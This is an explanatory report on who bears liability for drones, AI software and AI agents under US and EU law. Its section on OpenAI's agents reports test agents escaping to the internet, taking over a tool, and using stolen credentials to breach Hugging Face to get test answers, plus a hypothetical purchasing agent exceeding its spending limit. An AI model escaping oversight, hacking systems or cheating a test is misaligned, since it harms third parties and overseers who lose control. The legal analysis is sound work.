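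Coordinators would have more control than Tesla's safety monitors had in the passenger seat in Austin, but less than Rafaela Vasquez had in Uber's test car. A coordinator who saw a drone heading for a crane could send it higher if the software was still responding to commands.

The proposal sets no maximum number of drones per coordinator. The manufacturer would state a ratio in its operating instructions, and the FAA would consider, case by case, plans to fly several drones at once. The company could not give a coordinator more drones than that person could safely manage in both normal and emergency conditions.

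The reference to emergencies is the most useful part of this rule. One person might be able to watch 30 drones on a calm afternoon but be unable to cope when a storm forces all 30 to land, much as Waymo's remote staff struggled when a power cut stopped its cars across San Francisco. A ratio of drones to coordinators based on normal days would be far too high. Manufacturers have a reason to propose a high ratio, because customers save money by employing fewer coordinators, so the rule's effectiveness would depend heavily on how closely the FAA examined the figures.

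Coordinators and other operations staff could work at most 14 hours a day and 50 hours a week, with 10 consecutive hours of rest before reporting for duty and one day off a week. California has no comparable limit for people who drive ordinary robotaxis remotely. The NTSB's findings about Vasquez suggest that people watching a screen on which little happens would lose attention well before 14 hours.

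It is less clear whether every flight would need a coordinator. The fact sheet lists both the supervisor and the coordinator as required positions for certificated operators, but it is only a summary. DroneXL gives a more specific reading, in which the proposal requires a coordinator only if the manufacturer's instructions do, so a sufficiently capable drone could fly with no human watching. If that reading is right, and it may well be, the manufacturer could propose removing the last person with any role during the flight.

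### Why the FAA names no pilot

In the explanation published with the proposal, the FAA gives several reasons for not requiring a certificated pilot:

1. Automation has taken over much of the work, and "the role of the pilot has and will continue to decrease".
2. A drone has nobody on board who can take control, so the industry already relies on technology rather than human intervention for safety.
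3. Part 107 was written for individuals, including hobbyists who may not know the airspace rules, and for small drones that people fly largely by hand.
4. When control passes from a human to a system, responsibility should pass from the individual to the organisation that runs the system.

The fourth and strongest reason is that a company can prevent many more accidents than a coordinator can, because it chooses the drones, installs the updates, hires the staff and decides how many aircraft each person watches. Making one employee answerable for all of that would repeat the weakness of the Arizona case.

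The first reason is partly circular, because the FAA itself would prohibit the controls that a pilot needs. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), many operators objected in their comments that the proposal effectively ruled out ordinary piloting, since coordinators would give high-level commands through an automated system instead of flying the drone directly. Someone inspecting a damaged bridge might reasonably want to steer the drone manually to keep it beside a crack.

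The third reason explains only why a coordinator does not need joystick skills, which Part 107 never tested. The Part 107 test covers regulations and airspace, and a person responsible for 30 drones needs that knowledge at least as much as a photographer flying one. The FAA would rely on companies to teach it. Most large companies probably would, but a small one under pressure to start flying might teach it badly without the FAA finding out until something went wrong.

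### Thirty drones and one coordinator

Suppose a hospital group uses 30 drones to carry its own medicines and blood samples between clinics. Maya watches them from an office. After a faulty software update, one drone misjudges its position and hits another, and the wreckage injures a woman in a car park.

The comparison holds only if the drones carry the hospital's own goods. Part 107 waivers for flights beyond the pilot's sight do not cover carrying other people's property for pay. Companies that make such deliveries currently operate under Part 135, which was originally written for small airlines and charter flights.

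Under Part 107 with a waiver, Maya is the remote pilot in command of every drone. If she divides her attention equally, each drone gets two seconds a minute. The FAA would still question her first, and she would have to explain how she had planned for a loss of control. It could fine her or suspend her certificate. She would be close to a moral crumple zone, since she did not write the update and probably could not have prevented the collision.

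The FAA could also act against the hospital by withdrawing its waiver. It suspended a light show company's waiver after drones fell during a show in Orlando, Florida, in December 2024 and seriously injured a seven-year-old boy. Waivers have therefore already made companies partly answerable, although the rule still places the duty on the pilot.

Under Part 108 as proposed, the investigation would start with the hospital. The hospital would have to report the collision to the FAA if property damage exceeded $500, and its records would show who was assigned to the flight. The manufacturer would have to keep flight data for at least two years and give it to the FAA on request, which should make it easier to trace the fault to the update.

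| What went wrong | Part 107 with a waiver | Part 108 as proposed |
|---|---|---|
| The software failed without warning | Maya must show that she planned for a loss of control | The hospital, and the manufacturer if the drone did not meet the standards it had declared |
| A warning appeared while Maya was dealing with another drone | Maya | The hospital, if it gave her too many drones |
| The hospital ignored maintenance instructions | Maya for flying an unsafe drone, and the hospital through its waiver | The hospital and its supervisor |
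| An outside traffic service sent both drones along the same path | Maya, and the hospital through its waiver | The service provider, and possibly the hospital |

In the second case, Maya might deserve some blame if she had been watching television, as Vasquez was. Part 108 would leave the response mostly to her employer, which could retrain or dismiss her. The FAA might still be able to fine her for breaking the rules, but she would have no federal certificate to lose. If she moved to another drone company, her new employer might never learn about the accident.

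The last row covers a new kind of company that the FAA calls an automated data service provider. The FAA would approve and regulate these companies, which would supply services such as checking planned flights for conflicts. Under Part 107, the pilot remains responsible for avoiding collisions even when relying on such a service. The proposal would give the FAA a second company to hold responsible, but the hospital, the manufacturer and the provider could also blame one another for years.

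Neither rule determines who compensates the injured woman. She would sue under state law, probably the hospital for negligence and the manufacturer for a defective product. The hospital's breach of a federal duty could help her prove negligence, so Part 108 might make her case somewhat easier by placing more duties on the hospital. But the requirements listed in the fact sheet do not include liability insurance, which California requires for self-driving cars. A hospital could probably pay for a broken shoulder without insurance, but a new delivery company with few assets might not.

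### The pilots' objections

Pilots' groups, including the Air Line Pilots Association, a union, and the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), which represents private owners and pilots, oppose parts of the proposal. Daleo, a staff writer at the aviation magazine *Flying*, reported that they fear it would increase the danger to crewed aircraft. A coalition that includes AOPA asked the FAA to certify the key staff and to audit data service providers, with clear bans on conflicts of interest.

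The concern about conflicts of interest is well founded because an operator could be its own data service provider. If its drones were involved in a near miss, the same company would run the service meant to prevent it and hold much of the evidence about what happened.

Besides testing knowledge, certification would give coordinators a personal licence that they could lose. They would then have a reason to refuse an order to launch in bad weather, and could point to the licence when arguing with a manager. But certification would also make it easy to go back to blaming the coordinator for whatever the software did. The FAA could reduce this risk by certifying coordinators while limiting their legal duties to things they can control, such as staying attentive and refusing more drones than they can handle.

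The drone industry mostly welcomed the proposal. In *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations*, the trade association AUVSI calls it one of the most consequential regulatory developments in the history of commercial drones and argues that the patchwork of waivers and exemptions has limited the industry's growth. That is a good reason to adopt a general rule, but not to drop the pilot's certificate, which a general rule could have kept.

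Furchtgott-Roth, in a comment published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, points out that the FAA has issued thousands of exemptions without a rash of accidents. This is good evidence that drones can fly safely beyond a pilot's sight, but it provides little evidence about flying them without a certificated pilot, because the flights under Part 107 waivers all had one.

The industry is also divided. The delivery company DroneUp "unequivocally opposes" removing the remote pilot and calls the term "flight coordinator" ambiguous. Its position deserves some weight because dropping the certificate requirement would save a drone company money on training and recruitment. But DroneUp may also benefit from keeping a qualification that its pilots already hold.

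### Who has to give way

The most disputed part of the proposal would change the duties of crewed-aircraft pilots, who have no role in operating the drone. Today drones must give way to all crewed aircraft. Under Part 108, a drone would still have to yield near airports and heliports, in the busy airspace around large airports, over the most densely populated areas, and to any aircraft that broadcasts its position electronically. Elsewhere, a crewed aircraft that did not broadcast its position would have to yield to the drone.

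Suppose a police helicopter flying low over farmland without broadcasting its location, as some law enforcement flights legally may, collides with one of the hospital's drones. The current rules make the drone's pilot responsible for giving way, but the proposal would shift that responsibility to the helicopter pilot. Drones would broadcast their location through a system called Remote ID, but crewed aircraft cannot receive it, according to DroneXL, so the helicopter pilot would have to spot a small object by eye. Only over the most densely populated areas would the drone need equipment to detect aircraft that do not broadcast.

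In such a collision, the blame would legally fall on a person who had little chance of preventing it. A private pilot could avoid this by fitting a device that broadcasts the aircraft's position, which the FAA presumably wants to encourage. But pilots who had not yet fitted one, or whose device had failed in flight, would still bear the risk.

Helicopter operators also object to the FAA's proposal to give drones priority within 50 feet of structures such as power lines and bridges, and to relax the drones' duty to detect other aircraft there. The FAA expects few crewed aircraft in that space, but VAI's *Part 108*, from the helicopter industry's trade association, reports that a small sample of its members flew more than 25,000 hours a year in such places. Some of those crews repair power lines, so the FAA's assumption looks wrong for at least one group of pilots.

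### Waiting for the final rule

The FAA received more than a million comments on the proposal. In January 2026 it reopened the comment period until 11 February, but only for comments on right of way and the devices that broadcast an aircraft's position. The new round did not cover the supervisor and coordinator roles, so any change to them would have to be based mainly on the earlier comments.

The reopened period ran past 1 February 2026, the deadline President Trump had set for the final rule in an executive order. DroneXL (2026) attributes the delay to the dispute over right of way. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later found gaps in the FAA's planning for how crewed aircraft and drones would communicate and avoid collisions.

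On 10 July 2026 the FAA sent the final rule to the White House office that reviews regulations, without making its contents public (Harrison 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*). The office still had it on 3 December (Ryan 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). Congress gave the FAA 16 months from the proposal to issue the final rule, so the deadline is 7 December. The FAA had published the proposal almost a year after the deadline for doing so.

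The roles in the final rule may differ from those proposed. The FAA has changed drone rules after public comment before. For example, it dropped a plan to make drones transmit their identity over a network as well as by radio. Requiring coordinators to be certificated would be a larger change, because it would partly reverse the agency's reasoning about pilots.

### Operators and remote pilots in the European Union

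The European Union assigns duties to both the operator and the remote pilot. Under Regulation 2019/947, which has applied since the end of 2020, the operator is the person or company that runs the drones. The remote pilot is always a human. A companion regulation defines the pilot's role to include someone who only monitors an automatic flight, as long as they can intervene and change its course at any time.

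The regulation divides flights into three categories by risk. Low-risk flights in the "open" category need no prior authorisation, but the pilot must generally keep the drone in sight. Flights beyond the pilot's sight usually fall into the "specific" category, where the operator has to assess the risks and obtain authorisation from a national aviation authority. The "certified" category covers the most dangerous operations, such as carrying people.

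In the specific category, the operator must write the procedures, ensure its staff are competent and designate a remote pilot for each flight. The pilot must follow the authorisation, avoid any risk of collision with crewed aircraft and stop a flight that becomes dangerous. Maya can change a drone's heading and altitude from her screen, so in Europe she would probably be its remote pilot, whatever her job title. If the software failed without warning, she would have a good argument that she had broken none of the pilot's duties. The hospital would have to show that its procedures and maintenance were adequate.

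Under the regulation, a flight is autonomous only if the remote pilot cannot intervene. Such flights are not permitted in the open category. In the specific category, an operator can obtain authorisation for them, but its procedures must allocate the tasks a remote pilot would otherwise perform during every phase of the flight. If the hospital removed Maya's controls, it could no longer treat her as the pilot, and it would have to satisfy the authority that a person or system was performing her tasks.

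The European test links the individual's duties to their power over the drone more closely than either American rule does. Under Part 107 a pilot stays fully responsible even when they can do very little, while under Part 108 a coordinator who can redirect a drone may have few legal duties of their own. The European test is crude in one respect, because a person who can intervene in any of 30 flights may not be able to intervene in all of them in time. The national authority has to consider that when it authorises the operation. Each member state also sets its own penalties, so the fine for ignoring the same warning could differ between France and Germany.

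## AI software under enacted law: California's AB 316 and the European Union's human overseer

European drone law treats a person who can intervene in the flight as the remote pilot, but most AI software has no pilot or driver whose role a legislature could redefine. A chatbot that answers customers, or a program that ranks job applicants, does the work of an employee, and employers are normally liable for their employees' mistakes. California and the European Union have both legislated for such software. California's AB 316 creates no new role and only bars defendants from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The EU's AI Act requires organisations to appoint human overseers for high-risk systems, but leaves other laws to determine who compensates people when an overseer fails.

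### One defence removed

AB 316 added section 1714.46 to California's Civil Code on 1 January 2026. It bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

AB 316 defines AI broadly enough to cover everything from search engines to the most advanced models, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis written for legislators. Software that drives a car seems to fit the definition too, which would put California at odds with Tennessee, where an owner can answer a claim by pointing out that the software was the driver. A robotaxi company that tried this in California would come close to the defence that AB 316 prohibits.

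The word "used" extends the rule well beyond technology companies. The rule covers a dentist whose website chatbot gives patients dangerous advice, and a business that adapts a model it bought. The patient must still prove a claim against the dentist, so the dentist is not automatically liable for what the chatbot writes.

Suppose a courier company in Sacramento uses AI navigation software that sends a van down a road closed for repairs, and the van hits a worker. The worker sues the courier company and the software's developer.

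| What a defendant might argue | Does AB 316 allow it? |
|---|---|
| The software chose the route by itself | No |
| The road had closed minutes earlier and nobody could have known | Yes, as evidence about foreseeability |
| Another car pushed the van into the worker | Yes, as evidence about causation |
| The van's driver was speeding past warning signs | Yes, as evidence of another person's fault |

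The three permitted arguments usually decide a negligence case. The enacted section expressly preserves them, along with any other defence the defendant may have.

### How much AB 316 changes

Legislators knew that they were removing a defence hardly anyone had used. The Assembly committee called it theoretical, found no sign that anyone had raised it in California and doubted that it would succeed. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025) found no defendant who had won with it. The Children's Advocacy Institute, one of the bill's sponsors, still wanted to settle the question early, arguing that courts had taken 25 years to decide that Amazon's marketplace was subject to the same product liability law as a corner shop. This is a fair but modest reason to legislate, since ruling out a bad argument in advance has few drawbacks.

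The technology trade group TechNet warned that AB 316 could amount to strict liability for any harm associated with AI. Another group, Chamber of Progress, complained that the bill restricted defendants' arguments before anyone had settled when plaintiffs could sue. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection correctly answered that the bill "does not alter the basis for liability", because a plaintiff must still prove every element of a claim.

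TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce had a better objection. They worried that courts would read the bill as excluding any evidence about how the AI behaved, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. The Senate Judiciary Committee replied that defendants could still present such evidence. The final text includes that assurance.

Because of that assurance, the law also does less than some supporters expected. The Assembly committee thought the bill could matter most when an AI tool did something its owner did not want and nobody could trace the action to a design choice. It quoted another committee's prediction that defendants would argue that the AI had acted unforeseeably, "a contention this bill seeks to foreclose". Under the enacted section, a company can still present evidence that the harm was unforeseeable. But it probably cannot treat the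 AI as an independent actor whose decision breaks the causal link between the company's carelessness and the injury, as a court might treat a burglar who took advantage of someone else's mistake.

AB 316 also does not attribute the AI's conduct to anyone. Employers are generally liable for what employees do within the scope of their work, even when the employer was careful. The Assembly committee wondered whether the owner of a rogue AI would argue that the system had gone beyond its duties, as employers sometimes do about staff. AB 316 would probably block that argument, but it does not make the owner liable for the AI as if it were an employee. Claims that require intent, such as fraud, have a similar problem, because the plaintiff must show that a human had the intent. Some proposals for AI agents would change this, but California has not enacted one.

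### Air Canada's chatbot

Both committees used the same Canadian case to explain the bill. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a full-fare ticket to his grandmother's funeral and claim the lower bereavement fare afterwards. The airline refused the discount because its policy required him to apply before the flight. It argued that he should have followed the chatbot's link to a page with the correct policy.

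In February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims online, ruled in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. It ordered the airline to pay CA$812.02, including fees. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers wrote that it "makes no difference" whether information comes from a static page or a chatbot.

The Air Canada case is famous because the airline supposedly claimed that its chatbot was a separate legal entity. The Senate committee's analysis repeats a BBC report that attributes those words to the airline. But in the passage that the Assembly committee quotes, the tribunal says that Air Canada "in effect" suggests this. The airline had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, and Rivers inferred what that argument would mean for a chatbot. The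 case is therefore weaker evidence that companies are eager to blame their software than its reputation would suggest.

Moffatt v. Air Canada is evidence that ordinary law can cope. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and he did so without a statute like AB 316. However, a Canadian small-claims decision does not bind any court in California. Moffatt would have won in much the same way under AB 316, because he would still have needed to show that the airline had been careless. His case was also easy, because the airline had published the correct rule on one page and let its chatbot state the wrong one to a customer. Carelessness is much harder to prove when software does something its makers never asked for.

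### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. AI agents are programs that carry out tasks with little human direction. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability without some of the safeguards it builds into its public products. Hugging Face's investigation indicated that the agents were trying to obtain the answers to a cybersecurity test.

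California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC on 16 November under laws older than AB 316. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and a section of the Civil Code on public nuisance, which is interference with rights that a community shares. Lansing (2026), in *Frontier AI Wants Autonomy. California Wants Accountability*, quotes the state's explanation that OpenAI's technology may be new but the prohibitions on harming and deceiving the public are not.

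The complaint holds OpenAI responsible throughout and calls the break-in "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face". It dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and describes the attack as "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. At a press conference, Bonta rejected the idea that "we can pass off the blame to machines" (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*).

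Bonta's remark closely matches the policy behind AB 316, but his lawyers do not need the statute. They accuse people at OpenAI of making bad decisions before any agent acted, so arguing that the agents acted autonomously would hardly help the company. The claim that OpenAI misled the public depends even less on the agents, since it concerns what the company said about its safety practices. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, after disclosing only 27 publicly.

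OpenAI has not publicly blamed the agents either. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. AB 316 leaves open this argument about what a reasonable AI company would have done. It could help OpenAI rebut the charge of carelessness, but it also makes the attack look more foreseeable.

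The nuisance claim looks harder to prove. The agents reached five customer datasets at one company, and OpenAI says the incident did not affect its own customers' data. Bonta therefore has to persuade a judge that the continuing risk to everyone with an internet connection interferes with a public right.

The financial penalties may be small. The state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law, which would total $400,000 if a court counted the 80 incidents as 80 violations by both defendants. Counting each misled customer as a violation would produce a far larger sum, and the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices. The most important remedy would probably be a court order to change how OpenAI tests its models. The attorney general has to ask a judge for that order because OpenAI needs no permit to test its agents, whereas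 California's motor vehicle department could itself order Waymo off the freeways.

### The suit that relies on AB 316

The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI on 29 September. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, quotes LASST's position that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents". Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that LASST cites section 1714.46 to stop OpenAI from arguing that the agents did the hacking by themselves.

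LASST alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law, which applies to anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer system or causes somebody to access it. AB 316 should stop OpenAI from arguing that the agents were the real hackers, but it does not prove that OpenAI knew. The complaint quotes an investigation by the research organisation METR, which found that some agents' reasoning described their conduct as "out of scope and unethical". If human employees had written that, a court could often attribute their knowledge to the company, but AB 316 has no rule for attributing what software "knows" to a company.

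LASST's stronger evidence concerns what people at OpenAI may have known. By its account, the agents first reached the internet by 26 May through a flaw in a software tool and took control of the tool a month later. OpenAI took the tool offline on 5 July and resumed testing on 7 July, three days before agents started using stolen credentials against Hugging Face. If OpenAI understood on 5 July how the agents had used the tool, it would have difficulty claiming that the attack was a surprise. LASST's claim about knowledge is much weaker if OpenAI thought the tool was only broken.

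LASST also has to show that it was injured itself. It cites dozens of staff hours spent briefing regulators and the public about the attack. Even if that entitles it to sue, OpenAI could argue that AB 316 does not apply, because the section refers to AI that allegedly "caused a harm to the plaintiff" and the agents harmed Hugging Face directly. A suit by Hugging Face would have avoided both problems, but LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, said the company was not taking action. LASST does not ask for damages, so neither suit fully tests AB 316 in an ordinary injury claim. OpenAI calls LASST's suit "completely without merit".

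### The overseer in the AI Act

By contrast, the EU's AI Act of 2024 starts with a human overseer who is supposed to prevent harm. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Some of these are safety components of products such as medical devices and lifts. Others do sensitive work, such as ranking job applicants, assessing creditworthiness or helping the police. Cars and aircraft are largely outside these duties because the EU regulates them separately, so the overseer is a different role from Germany's technical supervisor or the remote pilot of a drone.

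Article 14 addresses the provider, usually the company that develops the system. The provider must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. An overseer must be able to do the following, as far as is appropriate for the system:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- stay aware of the tendency to trust a machine's output too much
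- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure

When a system identifies someone at a distance from their face or other physical features, two people must also separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its work, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep any logs it controls for at least six months, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a serious risk.

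Authority is the most valuable of these conditions. Uber's safety driver could take the wheel, but she had no say over how the company tested its cars. An overseer under the AI Act must at least have the power to reject the system's output. Unlike Germany's rules on technical supervisors, the Act does not specify a qualification, and the deployer initially judges for itself whether someone is competent.

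### When oversight fails

Suppose a logistics company in Lyon uses an AI system to rank job applicants and assigns Sofia, from its personnel department, to oversee it. The system marks down people with long career breaks, which affects more women than men. Sofia approves the rankings, and the company rejects hundreds of qualified women.

| Why oversight failed | Sofia | Employer | Provider |
|---|---|---|---|
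| The system did not let her see or reverse the effect | No penalty under the Act | Possibly in breach if it noticed the problem and carried on | In breach of Article 14 |
| The employer gave her no training, or no power to change a ranking | No penalty under the Act | In breach of Article 26 | Probably not in breach of Article 14 |
| She had the training and power but approved every list unread | Her employer may discipline her | May have assigned her properly, but still had to monitor the system | Probably not in breach of Article 14 |

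Providers and deployers that break these rules face fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies. The Act sets no fine for Sofia personally because it places the duties on organisations. National employment law often limits what a careless employee must pay, and German courts, for instance, generally excuse slight negligence. Sofia could still be prosecuted under general criminal law if her carelessness killed or injured someone, which is more likely in a hospital than in a personnel department.

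This arrangement protects the overseer better than American traffic law protected Rafaela Vasquez. Its drawback, shown in the last row of the table, is that the employer might satisfy its duty to choose a suitable person even though nobody effectively checked the rankings. A regulator could then rely on the duty to monitor, and would have to consider how many applicants Sofia had to assess each day. If her workload made it impossible to check the rankings properly, the employer did not give her the necessary support.

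The AI Act lets the rejected women complain to a regulator and ask the employer to explain the system's part in the decision, but gives them no right to damages. Long-established discrimination law helps them more than the human overseer does. They can sue the employer under national law without proving that anyone intended to discriminate, and once they present facts that suggest discrimination, EU equality law requires the employer to disprove it.

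These duties do not apply yet. Amendments in 2026, from the European Commission's Digital Omnibus package, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as recruitment, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products. Systems already on the market by the new dates will mostly be exempt unless their design changes significantly, though public authorities must make theirs comply by August 2030. Until the duties apply, a company that appoints an untrained overseer does not breach Article 26, although the resulting harm may still support a claim under national law.

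### Software as a product

The rules on compensation will change sooner, because the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which counts software as a product, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers AI systems and software that runs on a remote server, but excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

The manufacturer is strictly liable, but an injured person must normally prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. This is difficult with software, so the directive eases the burden. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume the defect, the causal link or both, if the injured person shows that they are likely. The manufacturer may try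 to rebut these presumptions.

The directive also affects cases involving a human overseer, although it does not mention one. A third party's mistake does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim. If a defective AI system recommends ten times the right dose of a drug and a nurse mistakenly approves it, the manufacturer owes the patient full compensation and can then try to recover a share from the hospital. In the Benavides case in Florida, by contrast, Tesla owed only its own share of the compensatory damages. Once Article 14 applies, a court would probably also have to presume that a high-risk system was defective if people could not oversee it and it caused the type of harm that oversight was meant to prevent.

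Manufacturers keep one defence that resembles the unforeseeability argument under AB 316. They can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Member states may exclude this defence in some circumstances. Developers of AI whose behaviour is hard to predict will presumably use it, but showing that they did not find the defect themselves will not be enough.

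### The withdrawn directive

The Commission had proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in September 2022. It would have covered claims in which the victim must prove that someone was at fault, which the product rules exclude. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In some cases they would also have presumed that a proven fault had caused the AI's harmful output, for example when a deployer ignored the instructions for monitoring the system.

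The proposal would have spared victims from explaining how an opaque program turned a breach of duty into a harmful result, though it would not have made deployers or overseers liable without fault. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament responsible for it, opposed the withdrawal. Critics considered the proposal unnecessary alongside the AI Act and the revised product rules. Their argument is reasonable for physical injuries, where the product rules are generous to victims, but much weaker for job applicants, borrowers and businesses.

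| Harm in the EU | Revised Product Liability Directive | What national law decides |
|---|---|---|
| A defective system injures a patient | Manufacturer liable without fault | Whether the hospital or nurse was also negligent |
| A chatbot misleads an airline passenger about a fare | Not covered, since the loss is only financial | Contract, consumer and negligence claims |
| A recruitment system rejects women unfairly | Not covered | Discrimination claims, under shared EU principles |
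| AI agents break into a company's servers | Not covered, since only individuals can claim | Negligence and other fault-based claims |
| An overseer carelessly approves a harmful decision | Manufacturer liable only if the system was defective and the harm is of a type covered | Claims against the employer or the overseer |

If OpenAI's agents had broken into a company in Lyon, the company would therefore have depended on French law to establish who was at fault. The AI Act's requirement for a human overseer would probably not have helped either, because the Act generally exempts research and testing done before a system goes on the market.

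## Proposed liability rules for AI agents

California's AB 316 stops a company from blaming its software, but it does not settle which person or company should answer for what the software did. This question is hardest for AI agents, which carry out tasks such as buying stock, booking a hotel or writing code. The user sets a goal and the agent picks the steps, often without anyone approving them. Lawmakers and legal scholars have proposed treating the user as a kind of employer, treating the agent as a product, making owners and users liable by statute, and giving the agent legal personality or at least registering and insuring it.

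One example can test all of these rules. Omar runs a hardware shop in Columbus, Ohio, and subscribes to a purchasing agent. A software firm sells the agent, which runs on a model trained by a large AI company. Omar tells the agent to restock the shop for no more than $5,000. The agent finds a supplier whose page shows a price of $5,000 in large type, but the terms further down commit the buyer to twelve monthly deliveries at that price. The agent accepts, and Omar has a contract for $60,000.

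Under the electronic transactions law of most American states, software can form a contract that no human has reviewed, so Omar probably cannot get out of this one just because he never saw it. He could ask a court to cancel it because the page was misleading, and he would have a fair chance. But the court might find the page merely unclear, or the supplier might disappear with his money, and then somebody has to bear a loss of up to $55,000.

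### User, deployer and developer

Each party has a plausible excuse. Omar set a limit and the agent exceeded it. The software firm did not choose the supplier, and the company that trained the model had never heard of the shop. Legal scholars call this the "many hands problem". Ben Hayum, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, said in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) that it is still unsettled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, or whether users share responsibility for their instructions.

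Bills divide the roles differently. In the U.S. Senate, the *AI LEAD Act* (2025) would treat AI systems as products, and the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* would register the companies that offer agents. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would make owners and users responsible.

| | Omar | Software firm | Company that trained the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Deployer | Developer, and also a deployer if it runs the agent for customers | Developer |
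| AI AGENT Act, draft text | User, or provider if he runs the agent himself | Provider | No role unless it offers an agent |
| Ohio HB 469 | User, and probably owner | Owner and developer | Probably owner and developer |

Under the AI LEAD Act, Omar is a deployer because he uses the agent commercially, though he would think of himself as a customer. Ohio's bill defines an owner to include anyone who "creates, controls, deploys, operates, or otherwise exercises authority over" an AI system, which could describe all three parties. It does not specify how several owners would share a loss.

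### The user as principal

Agency law governs relationships in which one person, the agent, acts for another, the principal, and under the principal's control, as a lawyer does for a client. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) uses it to consider what AI agents should do and who should be liable when they cause harm. He does not claim that it already applies to software. Legally, an agent must agree to act for the principal, which a program cannot do.

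The comparison with human agents helps most on questions of authority. A human agent must interpret instructions as the principal would reasonably want, and sometimes has to ask for clarification. A human buyer who read the supplier's terms would have known that a year of deliveries exceeded Omar's limit, or would have phoned him. According to *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025), agency law can settle whether an agent had authority even when the principal never specified the act. Omar's case is easier because he gave a figure.

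The contract could still bind him if he had given the supplier good reason to believe that the agent could spend $60,000, for example by opening a trade account with a high credit limit. Lawyers call this apparent authority. A supplier that buried the total in its terms would struggle to show that it had relied on that belief in good faith.

If Omar is not bound by the contract, the comparison with a human agent no longer holds, because a human agent who exceeds their authority generally has to compensate the other side personally. An honest supplier that had already ordered the goods could not collect from a program, and might recover nothing unless the software firm had to pay.

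Agency law also covers harm to outsiders, which would matter if Omar's agent had broken into a wholesaler's website to find cheaper stock. Under the Restatement of Agency, an influential summary of American agency law, the principal is liable if the agent's wrongful act was within its actual authority or the principal later approved it. Kolt quotes an earlier scholar's objection that liability depends on how much control the principal has, so operators could avoid it "by failing to control the AI programs they operate". A business that gave its agent complete freedom would then be liable for less than one that supervised it closely.

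The best reply is another rule in the Restatement, which makes principals liable for negligence in selecting, training, supervising or otherwise controlling an agent. Under that rule, leaving an agent unsupervised would be grounds for liability rather than a defense. Omar could have put a $5,000 limit on the payment card at no cost, but he cannot inspect the model or test how often a misleading page fools it. Kolt proposes considering who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to remedy it. Here, both factors point mainly to the software firm.

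The negligence rule covers only foreseeable harm, and Kolt doubts that this limit suits agents whose behavior is hard to predict. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on American negligence law, makes the related argument that developers should not escape liability merely because an agent reached a harmful result by a novel route. Omar would not need this argument, since sellers have long misled buyers and that kind of harm is foreseeable.

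Kolt also notes that agency law requires more care from specialists, so a dedicated purchasing agent would have to meet a higher standard than a general assistant doing the same job. He worries that large developers would avoid building specialised agents and leave them to companies with fewer resources. This is possible, but customers also pay more for a specialist, partly because they can expect better work.

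If the supplier's own AI agent wrote the misleading page, Omar might be unable to prove fraud, which requires human intent. Ayres and Balkin (2024) warn in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that rules requiring intent could shield the use of AI from liability. They recommend objective standards, under which a court compares the conduct with what a reasonable person would have done. They would hold people responsible, because they do not regard the programs as responsible actors.

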